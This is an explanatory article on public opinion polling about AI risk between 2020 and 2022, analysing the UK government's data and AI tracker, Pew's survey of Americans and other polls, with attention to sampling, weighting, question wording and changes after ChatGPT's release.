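# Public opinion polling on AI risk before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

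## What pollsters asked about AI risk between 2020 and 2022

Between 2020 and the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, few pollsters asked the public at any length what they knew about artificial intelligence (AI), how they felt about it and what harm they expected from it. Much of the evidence comes from three surveys. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation started a tracker (a survey repeated with the same questions to measure change) of attitudes to data and AI. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about AI and technologies for enhancing human abilities. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked about AI, morality and sentience. All three collected their first answers in November and December 2021, so there is fairly full evidence for those two months but little for the rest of the period.

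Most people at the time encountered AI through voice assistants, facial recognition, news about driverless cars and social media algorithms, often without recognising it. *What Does the Public Think About AI*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites an international survey from October 2022 in which 68% of respondents had used common tools that rely on AI, while 41% did not know that the tools relied on it. A quarter did not know that virtual assistants use AI, compared with 45% for social media and half for email filters.

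### Five things a pollster can measure

*Awareness* is whether people have heard of AI and say they could explain it. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things people say matter most, regardless of how worried they are when asked about it. *Concern* is stated worry about AI, whatever its cause or degree. *Perceived threat* is agreement that AI may harm oneself, one's country or future generations. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes civilisation-scale harm, including human extinction.

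Awareness, concern, perceived threat and salience are different things, as a hypothetical respondent shows. Carol, a payroll clerk, has heard of AI and can roughly explain it, so she counts as aware. She tells an interviewer that AI worries her, which is concern. She also agrees that AI may harm her, because software might take over her job, which is perceived threat. But AI has almost no salience for her, because she had not thought about it for months before the interview and would have named hospitals and rent if asked for the country's most important problems. Human extinction has never crossed her mind. A pollster could correctly report that Carol is "worried about AI", but a careless reader could take this to mean that she fears human extinction.

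Carol's answers would also depend on whether they were prompted, meaning she chose from the pollster's list, or unprompted, meaning she used her own words. She might well tick machines escaping human control if it were on a list of dangers, but she would not mention it unprompted.

### How pollsters choose and count people

Pollsters usually question a few thousand people at most and infer from them what millions think, so the accuracy of a poll depends heavily on how they find respondents. The more expensive method is a probability panel, a standing group that the pollster recruits by random sampling, so that nearly everyone in the population had a chance of selection. For a quota sample, which is cheaper, the pollster takes volunteers, usually online, until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex. People who volunteer for online surveys may still differ from the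 population in ways that the quotas don't cover. When the subject is AI, an obvious possibility is that they are more comfortable with technology. Of 112 studies of opinion on AI, Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% used probability samples, while 39% used quotas or other adjustments and 43% recruited online with neither.

Suppose half the adults in a country are over 50, but a poll of 1,000 adults includes only 400 people over 50. If 200 of those 400 and 180 of the 600 younger respondents say that AI worries them, the raw result is 38%. Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Here each older respondent counts as 500/400 = 1.25 people and each younger one as 500/600, or about 0.83. The weighted count of worried people is 250 older and 150 younger, which raises the result to 40%.

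The margin of error estimates how far chance in selecting respondents could have moved a poll's result. At the usual 95% level, it is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. If 40% of 1,000 respondents give an answer, the margin is 3 percentage points (weighting adds a little), so the true share is probably between 37% and 43%. If the pollster repeats the survey a year later and finds 43%, the margin on the difference between the two polls is a little over 4 points, so the rise may be due to chance. The formula assumes random selection. Pollsters often quote a margin for volunteer samples too, but there it is only a rough guide. The margin doesn't account for badly worded questions in any kind of sample.

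### The wider record

The clearest question about extinction comes from just before the period. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined for respondents as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task (*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their GovAI report). They asked people to suppose that such machines could exist one day and to rate their overall long-run effect on humanity. Five per cent answered extremely good, 21% on balance good, 21% neutral and 22% on balance bad. Another 12% chose extremely bad, the option that mentioned possible human extinction, and 18% did not know.

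That 12% is the share of people who picked the worst outcome as the one they expected. It does not measure how probable the other 88% thought that outcome was. In an earlier survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for probabilities, and the researchers gave an average of 9% to an extremely bad outcome, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The median American respondent put the chance of the machines arriving by 2028 at 54%.

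Zhang and Dafoe also asked the same sample to rate a list of global risks, defined as events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. GovAI's *Appendix B* describes the AI risk as intended or unintended consequences that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". Over a ten-year horizon, respondents rated it the least likely risk on the list and the second least damaging. A year earlier, the polling company Morning Consult had found that 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. Zach Stein-Perlman compared the two results in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list he compiled for the research group AI Impacts. He took the contrast as a sign that people will call AI momentous when a question prompts them to, but that this doesn't affect their other answers. That seems right, and it is a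 reason to distrust any single percentage in this literature.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey devoted to AI around the start of the period. Researchers at Google and the polling company Ipsos questioned 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria in July 2019, and posted the paper in January 2020. They used online panels with quotas for age and sex, weighted the results, and warned that the samples did not represent the general population, least of all in Brazil, India and Nigeria. They did not define AI. When asked to describe it, people often wrote of computers or robots that think for themselves, and 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, compared with 13% from using products that contain it.

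Among respondents who had heard of AI, 29% expected it to be mostly good for society in the long term. The most common answer, at 41%, was that it could turn out either way, "depending on what happens". The share who expected mostly bad effects ranged from 4% in Nigeria to 17% in the United States. The specific fears the researchers offered were ordinary ones, such as job losses, which 53% of respondents expected, and less privacy, which 52% expected.

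Kelley and colleagues also asked people, without suggesting answers, what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. Twenty-three per cent gave answers that the coders classed as worrying, from 9% in India to 33% in Canada. Some of these people wrote about robot overlords. But the coders grouped the fear that AI "takes over" with surveillance, job loss and plain dislike, so the figure measures general concern and can't be used to estimate how many people had catastrophe in mind.

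The World Risk Poll asked far more people a single blunt question. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissions the poll, and Gallup, a polling company, conducts it. It asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years (wording quoted in The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*). The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (2020) analysed the 2019 round, which had 154,195 respondents in 142 countries. Worldwide, 41% chose help and 30% chose harm. In the 2021 round, which surveyed 125,000 people in 121 countries, 39% chose help and 28% chose harm, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*.

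The world averages barely moved, though they cover different sets of countries, and regions differed widely. In 2021, 51% of people in Eastern Africa expected mostly harm, against 13% in Eastern Asia, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. The oddest change was in North America, where the share expecting harm fell from 47% to 34% between the rounds and the share expecting help fell from 41% to 33%. That left a third of respondents choosing neither in 2021, up from 12%. It is unlikely that so many people lost an opinion in two years, and a change in how interviewers asked the question or recorded the answers may explain some of the increase. People who answered "mostly harm" could have been thinking of unemployment or of something worse.

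### Direct questions about catastrophe

Two polls from this period came close to the subject. For one of them, Stevens Institute of Technology, a university in New Jersey, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,200 American adults online on 8–10 September 2021. Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 67% were concerned about AI "becoming uncontrollable" and 57% about its gaining consciousness. It also reports that 52% thought AI would probably become smarter than humans and 51% thought humans would probably be unable to control it.

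These figures are high, but they come from a prompted list of 18 possible bad consequences, most of which respondents found concerning. Loss of privacy (74%), irresponsible use (72%) and fewer jobs (71%) all ranked above loss of control. Only about half the sample rated each item, so the margin of error is closer to 3 points than the 2 that Morning Consult gives for the whole poll, and the order of neighbouring items means little. A bigger problem is that "uncontrollable" could suggest a trading program that gets out of control to one respondent and human extinction to another. The same sample was fairly content with AI overall, with 48% saying that the positives of wider use outweighed the negatives and 29% saying the opposite.

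The other poll, run by the polling company YouGov in 2022, did mention extinction. It asked British adults which threats to human survival the government should be preparing for, and 43% included robots or AI, up from 27% in 2016, the largest rise of any threat on the list. YouGov also asked them to choose up to three causes most likely to bring about human extinction. In the poll's tables, *Human extinction 2022* (2022), the most common choices were nuclear war (43%), climate change (42%) and a pandemic (30%). The table lists answers from most to least popular, and robots and AI appear below a religious apocalypse, which 5% chose, so their share must have been 5% or less.

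So the same Britons could support preparing for a danger that very few of them put among the most likely. This was true of other dangers too, such as the bees dying out, which 72% wanted plans for and 16% thought a likely cause of extinction. Respondents can easily agree that a government should prepare, so the 43% is better read as a sign that the idea of an AI threat had become respectable than as a count of people who expected one. The rise could have happened at any time in the five and a half years between the two polls.

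Other researchers asked about advanced AI or the distant future without asking about disaster. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI* (2024) describes a March 2021 survey in which Jason Jones and Steven Skiena asked nearly 500 American adults whether a machine could match a human at any intellectual task, whether anyone should build it and whether it should have human rights. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2022 survey of 524 local elected officials, in which 37% expected the overall impact of AI up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In a second sample a year later, after ChatGPT's release, 22% expected a positive impact and 55% a negative one. Officials are not the general public, but no comparable pair of polls on so long a horizon exists for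 ordinary Americans.

### Whether these years were a lull

Polling on AI in general continued. Dreksler and colleagues found a steady rise in publications in a database of 189 opinion surveys dated 2014 to 2023. A German project, MeMo:KI, questioned about 1,000 people a month from 2020, and the UK business department tracked awareness of AI and feelings about it from 2019 to 2022. However, 92% of the surveys in the database are academic, and academics publish late. Google and Ipsos, for instance, collected answers in 2019 for a 2021 conference paper. Fieldwork could therefore have dipped during the pandemic even as publications rose.

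The record is thinner in the United States. AI Impacts lists 45 surveys of the American public that it considers high-quality. Five date from 2017 and 2018, none from 2019, four from 2020 to 2022, and 35 from the first ten months of 2023, counting by date of fieldwork, or of publication where the list gives no fieldwork date. The list is incomplete (it omits the Sentience Institute's 2021 survey), and one or two additions would erase the difference between 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, but no plausible number of missing surveys would erase the jump in 2023.

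The list does show a gap in polling on severe risk. Four of its American polls from 2015 to 2018 touched on the subject: Monmouth University's in 2015, Morning Consult's in 2017, one by the Brookings Institution in 2018, in which 32% called AI a threat to humans, and Zhang and Dafoe's. The list has no question on extinction from 2020 to 2022, and the closest wording is "becoming uncontrollable". Then in April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. "Lull" is a strong word for the gap, since there had been only four such polls in the four years from 2015 to 2018. Outside the United States and Britain the evidence is too thin even for that judgement, because the World Risk Poll did not separate severe harm from other kinds.

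The gap matters most for working out when opinion changed. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that 44% of Americans were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. When Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023, 55% were worried, but by then ChatGPT was two months old and 60% of the sample had heard of it or of similar systems. No American pollster on the list had repeated the question in between, so worry may have grown slowly over the seven years or jumped in the last two months.

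## Awareness and priority: the UK government's tracker

Britain has a better record of the year before ChatGPT, because the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) ran its tracker twice in that time. The polling company Savanta interviewed 4,250 UK adults online between 29 November and 20 December 2021, and another 4,320 between 27 June and 18 July 2022. CDEI planned two waves a year, according to *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the web page that launched the tracker in March 2022. But the third wave didn't come until August 2023, so the tracker has no data from the four months before ChatGPT's release or the eight months after it.

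AI was a side topic in the tracker, which mostly covered data, including whether people would share personal information with the National Health Service (NHS) and which organisations they trusted to keep it safe. In both waves, respondents chose the greatest risk from a list of risks from the use of data. The most common choice was that organisations would fail to hold data securely and hackers might steal it (25% in 2021, 28% in 2022). CDEI had no such list for AI until 2023.

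### The online sample and the telephone group

The online respondents were a quota sample. According to CDEI's guide to the 2021 data, they had signed up to a survey panel and received a small payment for taking part. Savanta set quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity and social grade, and weighted the results by the same traits. It excluded first-wave respondents from the second wave in case the first questionnaire had taught them something about the subject. The two waves therefore surveyed different people, so the results cannot show whether any individual changed their mind.

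An online survey about technology misses people who avoid going online, so Savanta also telephoned 200 people with very low digital familiarity in each wave. To qualify, a person had to meet three of five conditions, such as not using email or usually needing help from family and friends with the internet. In 2021 these respondents were 71 on average, and all were white. Although 47% of them used the internet every day, CDEI's launch page wrongly describes them as having no internet access.

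CDEI has good reason to keep the telephone respondents' answers separate from the rest. People may answer an interviewer differently than they answer a question on a screen. The telephone group also doesn't represent the country, and adding 200 such people to the online sample would not make that sample representative. The two telephone groups aren't comparable with each other either, because Savanta changed the qualifying conditions in 2022 and started weighting the results. Results from such a small group can be unstable. Among telephone respondents who had heard of AI, the share who expected it to affect society badly rose from 3% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Some of that rise may be a real change, but fewer than 160 people answered each time.

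### Awareness and overclaiming

In 2021, 90% of the online sample had heard of AI and 63% said they could explain it at least partially, according to CDEI's report on the first wave, *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022). Only 34% of telephone respondents said they could explain it. By the summer of 2022, the online figures were 89% and 56%.

CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022), the report on the second wave, describes the fall as from 50% to 46%. Those figures must include only people who chose the "partial" answer. Another 13% in 2021 and 10% in 2022 said they could explain AI in detail, which brings the totals to 63% and 56%. The same report gives the 56% figure a few paragraphs later.

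A fall of 7 points is well beyond chance, because the margin of error on the difference between two samples of this size is about 2 points. The second set of volunteers probably differed from the first in some way that the weighting didn't correct, such as how confident they were with technology, since several million people are unlikely to have forgotten what AI was in six months. This suggests that other answers in the tracker can also move by several points between waves without any change in the public.

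People may also claim knowledge that they don't have. In 2021 Savanta showed respondents a list of technology terms, including "algorithms" and "deep fakes", and asked whether they would understand someone who used them. One term, "neural turbines", was made up. Men, Londoners, people under 45 and people who worked with data and technology were more likely to claim to understand it. Men were also more likely than women to say they could explain AI (70% against 56%), and overclaiming may explain some of that gap. CDEI adds that women tend to rate their own knowledge lower in surveys.

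People who used devices less often were more likely than frequent users to claim that they understood the invented term "neural turbines", though they claimed to understand fewer of the real terms. CDEI also sorted the sample into six groups by attitude, and the group that reported the least internet use was the most likely to claim the fake term. These people were filling in an online questionnaire for money, and some of them may also have been clicking without reading. CDEI warns of overclaiming next to its awareness figures but doesn't adjust them, so 63% is best read as an upper estimate of how many people could have explained AI.

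### Feelings and expectations

CDEI asked respondents who had heard of AI to type one word for how they felt about it. In 2021, many wrote "worry", "scary", "concern" or "nervous". Many others wrote "robots", "computers" or "future" instead of a feeling, which suggests they thought of AI as something still to come. Some wrote "good" or "excited".

CDEI published the answers as word clouds, which make the worry look more widespread than it was because the most common words are the largest. The counts for 2022 are in *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the report on the fourth wave by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Of the 3,132 valid answers, 292 (about 9%) were "scary", the most common word, 228 were "robot" and 171 were "worried". A single word also doesn't show what people were scared of. Pew asked worried Americans for their reasons, as the next section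 describes.

Answers to a more structured question in 2022 were milder. CDEI asked people to rate the overall effect AI would have on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and counted scores of 0 to 3 as negative, 4 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as positive. Among the 3,838 people who had heard of AI, 21% were negative, 58% moderate and 16% positive. The bands are lopsided, because 3 and 7 are equally far from the midpoint but only 3 fell outside the moderate band. The result is good evidence that few people held strong views in either direction, but it doesn't reliably show that pessimists outnumbered optimists.

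Not everyone who found AI scary expected it to do harm. In the 2023 wave, 53 of the people who gave AI a positive rating chose "scary" as their word, compared with 42 who chose "interest" and 31 who chose "excited".

People's comfort with AI depended on what it was used for. The 2021 questionnaire asked about several decisions that AI might support, and its wording favoured AI. Respondents had to imagine that a human would interpret the AI's recommendation, that the process would be quicker than a human working alone, and that the system used information considered unbiased. With those assumptions, 60% were comfortable with AI helping to choose which web pages a search engine recommends, while 32% were uncomfortable, though they had probably been using such search engines for years. For judging from medical images whether to refer a patient for cancer treatment, 59% were comfortable with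 AI helping. For deciding which applicants should get a job, 45% were comfortable and 49% uncomfortable. For deciding which prisoners to release early, the figures were 38% and 55%.

Expectations in 2022 followed a similar pattern. Most people thought AI would have a good effect on day-to-day tasks (59%) and healthcare (57%). Opinion was almost evenly split on job opportunities for people like them (33% expected a good effect and 34% a bad one) and on how fairly society treats people (29% good and 28% bad).

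A lack of understanding may partly explain negative views of AI. In 2022, 28% of people with low digital familiarity gave AI a negative rating, against 18% of those with high familiarity. However, when CDEI held other characteristics such as age and gender constant, people who said they could explain AI were more hopeful than others about its effects on convenience and healthcare but less hopeful about its effects on jobs and fairness.

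### Why so few people called AI an important issue

In 2022 CDEI also gave respondents a list of issues and asked which were the most important facing the country "for you personally at this time". Only 2% chose the use of data and AI in society, while 57% chose the economy, 28% health and 23% climate change. Respondents could choose more than one issue, since these shares add up to more than 100%, and CDEI's reference to the "top three" implies a limit of three. The 2% therefore includes everyone who put data and AI anywhere in their top three. The figure would probably have been even lower if respondents had been asked to name issues without a list.

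The question measures salience. Respondents had only three choices, so they had to leave out any issue they ranked fourth or lower, however much it worried them. But CDEI took the result to mean that fears about AI were "dramatically lower" than fears about other issues.

In the tracker's 2022 sample, 786 people rated AI negatively, but only about 86 people, or 2%, named data and AI among their most important issues. Even if all 86 were among the 786, roughly nine in ten of those who rated AI negatively left data and AI out.

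An issue's rank also depends on what else is happening. Between the two waves, the share choosing COVID-19 fell from 56% to 20%, and the share choosing the economy rose from 33% to 57%. In June 2022, about two weeks before the second wave began, a Google engineer said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. CDEI's news monitoring picked up a cluster of stories about the claim, but respondents were evidently more concerned about the cost of living.

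### What changed after ChatGPT

Savanta ran the third wave online from 11 to 23 August 2023, with 4,225 interviews, and the fourth in the summer of 2024, with 4,947. Several questions stayed the same, though not all of them go back to 2021.

| Online sample | Late 2021 | Summer 2022 | August 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI | 90% | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Could explain it at least partially | 63% | 56% | 66% | 71% |
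| Rated its effect on society 0 to 3 | – | 21% | 25% | – |
| Rated its effect on society 8 to 10 | – | 16% | 14% | – |
| Expected a bad effect on job opportunities | – | 34% | 43% | 40% |

*A dash means that there is no comparable figure.*

ChatGPT's apparent effect on public understanding depends on the starting year. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, in its report on the 2023 wave, describes a substantial increase in understanding, from 56% in 2022 to 66% in 2023. The rise since 2021 is only 3 points, barely more than chance could produce. If the 2022 figure was low because of an unusual sample, most of the apparent increase from 2022 to 2023 was also due to that sample.

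The same caution applies to the rise in pessimism. The negative share grew by 4 or 5 points between 2022 and 2023 (CDEI later restated the 2022 figure as 20%, probably because of rounding). That is more than chance would explain, but smaller than the odd fall in claimed understanding between the first two waves. The rating question in this form began in 2022, so the 2023 result can be compared with only one earlier wave. The one-word answers moved in the same direction. "Scary" rose from 9% of valid answers in 2022 to 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024, while "robot" fell from 7% to 3%.

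The change in views about jobs is more convincing because it is larger. In 2022 people were evenly divided, but by August 2023 the share expecting a bad effect had risen to 43% and the share expecting a good one had fallen from 33% to 22%. Opinion on fairness moved less, from an even split to 31% expecting a bad effect and 22% a good one.

For the 2024 ratings, DSIT redrew the bands so that 6 to 10 counted as positive, 0 to 4 as negative and only 5 as neutral. The results, 43% positive and 33% negative, gave the appearance of a sudden return of optimism, but a person who answered 7 in both 2023 and 2024 would have moved from neutral to positive. The published percentages therefore can't show whether opinion improved after 2023.

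CDEI also changed the list of national issues for 2023, removing COVID-19 and adding the cost of living. In 2024 the cost of living was the most common choice at 56%, followed by health (35%), the economy (33%) and immigration (31%). Climate change, crime and housing tied for fifth at 17%. Data and AI were not among these seven issues, so they still had low salience more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

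The figure most directly relevant to severe risk comes from a question added in 2023. It opened with the statement that some people had suggested there may be risks to society from AI, and respondents then chose up to three of the greatest from a list. Job losses came first (45%), followed by the loss of human creativity and problem-solving (35%) and humans losing control of AI (34%). Fewer chose cyber-crime and terrorism (23%) or bias leading to unfair outcomes (14%).

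CDEI calls both loss of control and cyber-crime "existential risks", and thinks people chose them partly because of news coverage in the preceding months. That may be right, but there are no earlier answers to test it against. Morning Consult's 2021 American figure is much higher but not comparable, because its respondents rated each danger separately instead of choosing between them. Respondents could choose loss of control as one of AI's greatest risks without expecting it to happen. About 1,440 people in the 2023 sample chose it, but only about 1,000 rated AI's overall effect as negative, so at least three in ten of those who chose it did not give a negative rating.

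## Concern and excitement: Pew's survey of Americans

Pew surveyed a probability panel, so its sample is more trustworthy than the British tracker's volunteers. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022), published on 17 March 2022, reports the answers of 10,260 American adults surveyed online between 1 and 7 November 2021. Pew lends tablets to panel members without internet access at home. It gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the full sample.

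Pew used a probability panel, but only about 3% of the people it first approached ended up answering this survey. About 12% answered its recruitment surveys, 69% of those it then invited joined the panel, 42% of those who joined were still active in 2021, and 89% of active members responded. Pew weighted the results by education, party, internet use and other traits, which corrects for only some of the bias this nonresponse can cause.

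All respondents answered general questions about AI. Pew then randomly assigned half of them to answer detailed questions about three uses of AI: facial recognition by police, social media companies' algorithms for finding false information, and driverless cars. The other half answered questions about three human enhancements: brain implants that speed up thinking, gene editing to protect babies from disease, and robotic exoskeletons, which are wearable frames with built-in AI that make manual workers stronger.

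### The main result and the people in the middle

Pew told respondents that AI computer programs were "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, for instance recognizing speech or pictures", then asked how the increased use of such programs in daily life made them feel. Thirty-seven per cent were more concerned than excited, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% were equally concerned and excited. A journalist could accurately have reported that 82% of Americans were at least as concerned as excited, or that 63% were at least as excited as concerned.

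Rainie and colleagues describe the 45% as ambivalent. Some of them probably had both strong hopes and strong fears. Others may have felt little of either, or had no settled view and picked the least committal option. The question had no "not sure" option, and fewer than 0.5% of respondents skipped it. Many people chose "not sure" where Pew offered it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99* (2022), the full list of questions and results, shows that 41% were not sure whether people could design AI programs that consistently make fair decisions in complex situations.

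People who knew less about AI were no more likely to choose "equally", which suggests the answer was not mostly a polite way of saying "don't know". In 2021, 44% of people with a high school education or less chose it, compared with 47% of those with a postgraduate degree. Pew repeated the question in December 2022 alongside a six-question quiz on everyday uses of AI. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, found that 47% of people who got every quiz question right chose "equally", compared with 43% of those who got two or fewer right.

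The middle option was also less popular when Pew asked about particular uses of AI, where 16% to 27% chose it. That would make sense if people liked some uses and disliked others, and so felt about equally concerned and excited about AI as a whole. But a concrete question is also easier to answer for someone with no settled view, so this evidence is weaker than the quiz result. Most of the 45% probably did have mixed feelings, but the survey doesn't show how strong those feelings were.

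Republicans and people who leaned Republican were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned (45% against 31%). People without a bachelor's degree were also more likely to be mainly concerned than those with one (40% against 32%).

### Reasons in people's own words

Pew asked concerned Americans to give the main reason for their concern in their own words, then sorted the replies into categories. The most common reason was the loss of human jobs (19%), followed by surveillance, hacking and digital privacy (16%) and a lack of human connection or human qualities (12%). Eight per cent wrote that AI would become too powerful or outsmart people, and another 8% that people would misuse it. Fewer mentioned over-reliance on technology (7%) or mistakes by AI (6%), and a fifth wrote nothing.

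Pew Research Center asked this question only of the 37% who were more concerned than excited, so the percentages are shares of that group. The 8% who named AI's growing power as their main reason for concern were therefore about 3% of all American adults (0.08 × 0.37 ≈ 0.03), and those who named job losses were about 7%.

That 3% includes only people who raised the fear first, and many more may have held it. Someone who worried mostly about jobs and a little about machines outsmarting people would probably have written only about jobs. Pew also did not ask the question of the 45% who said they were equally concerned and excited. If they had named AI's power as often as the concerned group did, the share would have been a little under 7% of all adults.

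Few Americans in Pew's survey mentioned a powerful AI first when they gave their own reasons for concern. But in an earlier Morning Consult poll that listed loss of control, two-thirds of respondents called it a concern, and a third of the British tracker's respondents later chose it as one of AI's greatest risks.

The people in the 3% may not all have had a catastrophe in mind. Rainie and colleagues quote a woman in her 60s who had read that "robots can end up making decisions that we have no control over". She could have meant the end of human rule or a computer rejecting a loan application. Among people who were more excited than concerned, 2% wrote that other people's fears came from science fiction.

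### How opinion changed with the use

Americans who were uneasy about AI in general could still be enthusiastic about a particular use. Fifty-seven per cent said they would be excited if AI could do household chores, and about 19% said they would be concerned. Nine per cent said they would be excited if AI could make important life decisions for people, while about three-quarters said they would be concerned, most of them "very concerned". Opinion was much more evenly divided on AI that could diagnose medical problems, with 40% excited and 35% concerned.

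More Americans were excited (46%) than concerned (26%) about AI doing repetitive tasks at work, but concern varied with education. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022), 36% of people with a high school education or less were concerned, compared with 12% of people with a postgraduate degree. This is likely because less educated workers do more of these tasks and could lose their jobs.

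Police use of facial recognition was more popular than the general mood would suggest. Forty-six per cent of respondents called its widespread use a good idea for society, 27% called it a bad idea, and 27% were not sure. Sixty-nine per cent thought that police would definitely or probably be able to track everyone's location at all times. Since only 54% did not call the technology a good idea, at least 15% of the sample must have expected police to have this ability and approved anyway. But 70% of respondents said that a match should not be enough for an arrest if there was even a small chance that the program was wrong.

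Driverless cars were less popular. Only 26% thought their widespread use would be a good idea, while 44% thought it would be a bad one, and 63% would not want to ride in one. Yet 39% expected driverless cars to reduce deaths and injuries on the road, compared with 27% who expected an increase. So some people who expected safer roads still didn't call the cars a good idea. They may have had other drawbacks in mind, since 83% expected people who drive for a living to lose their jobs and 76% thought hackers could easily make the cars unsafe.

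People who had heard more about a technology liked it more in some cases and less in others. Among those who had heard a lot about driverless cars, 45% called them a good idea, compared with 11% of those who had heard nothing. But people who had heard a lot about facial recognition were more likely to call it a bad idea.

Americans were most reluctant to let computer programs make final decisions. Only 13% favoured this for deciding who is a good candidate for parole, and 64% opposed it. The British tracker found more support for AI that only helps a human with such decisions, though the two surveys covered different countries and offered different answer options.

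### Higher standards and fear of regulation

Eighty-seven per cent of respondents wanted driverless cars to be tested to a higher standard than ordinary cars, while 11% thought the existing standards were enough. Large majorities also wanted higher standards for brain implants (83%), gene editing (80%) and exoskeletons (72%). Respondents were more divided when Pew asked about the government's role. In regulating driverless cars, 55% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough and 43% that it would go too far. Democrats were more often concerned about too little regulation (69% to 29%), and Republicans about too much (59% to 39%).

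At least 30% of the sample must have both wanted higher standards and feared too much regulation, because at most 13% did not ask for a higher standard. Republicans made up 42% of Pew's weighted sample, so even if everyone who did not ask for a higher standard had been a Republican, about seven in ten Republicans would still have wanted one.

These views are compatible because Pew asked about testing without specifying who would set or enforce the standard. When Pew asked who should play a major role in setting standards for driverless cars, 62% chose the companies that develop them, 54% the people who use them and 53% federal agencies. Only 38% of Republicans wanted a major federal role, compared with 66% of Democrats. A Republican could therefore want demanding tests but prefer that carmakers design them with little federal involvement.

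The 87% figure probably overstates how many people would accept the consequences of a higher standard, because the pollster mentioned no delay or extra cost. The regulation question had no middle option, so people who expected the government to get regulation about right had to choose a side, which may have made the parties look further apart than they were.

Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life and more worried about overregulation of driverless cars. A rise in concern about AI therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in support for regulating it.

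### The same question after ChatGPT

Pew has kept asking its main question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series.

| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
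| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

*The August 2023 survey began on 31 July.*

The second survey began on 12 December 2022, twelve days after ChatGPT's release, and found almost no change in concern. About four-fifths of the people Pew invited had been on the panel in November 2021, so a change in who was surveyed is unlikely to have hidden a rise. The share who were mainly excited fell by 3 points, slightly more than chance would explain, but Pew had also reworded the question, replacing "artificial intelligence computer programs" with "artificial intelligence (AI)". It is therefore unlikely that concern was rising quickly before ChatGPT, or that the release immediately alarmed the public.

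Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but the timing also fits other causes. In the same months, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and prominent AI researchers publicly warned of human extinction. Pew has no survey from between December and the end of July that could separate the effects of these events, and it could not compare Americans who had lived through them with a similar group who had not.

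The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI also grew, from 26% to 33%, according to Pew figures that OODA Loop reproduced. That increase was half the 14-point rise in concern, so many people who already knew something about AI probably became more worried too.

Direct experience of chatbots does not explain the rise well. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, published in August 2026, breaks the series down by age. Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by 16 points among people aged 50 and over and by 13 points among those under 30. The difference between the two increases could be chance, but concern clearly rose at least as much among older people, who use chatbots less. Later, chatbot use grew without a matching rise in concern. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026)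 reports that 49% of Americans used chatbots in Pew's most recent survey on the subject, up from 33% two years earlier, while concern stayed between 50% and 52%. Most likely, ChatGPT prompted a great deal of news and argument about AI, which changed more minds than using the chatbot did.

Overall concern has been steady since 2023, but it has changed within age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Expectations about jobs may partly explain the increase among young adults. In 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

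The gap between the parties also closed. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Since 2021, concern had risen by 20 points among Democrats but only 5 among Republicans. ChatGPT alone does not explain this difference. Democrats may have reacted to it much more strongly, or something else may have changed their minds later.

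Castro, an analyst quoted by TechNewsWorld, argued that concern was growing because people now meant something different by AI, and that respondents in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies". Pew's wording supports this argument. The 2021 question included a definition that mentioned speech and pictures, while the 2026 question has no definition, which leaves respondents free to think of chatbots. Some of the 15-point rise since 2021 may therefore come from people whose views on speech recognition have changed little, but who now have a different technology in mind when they answer.

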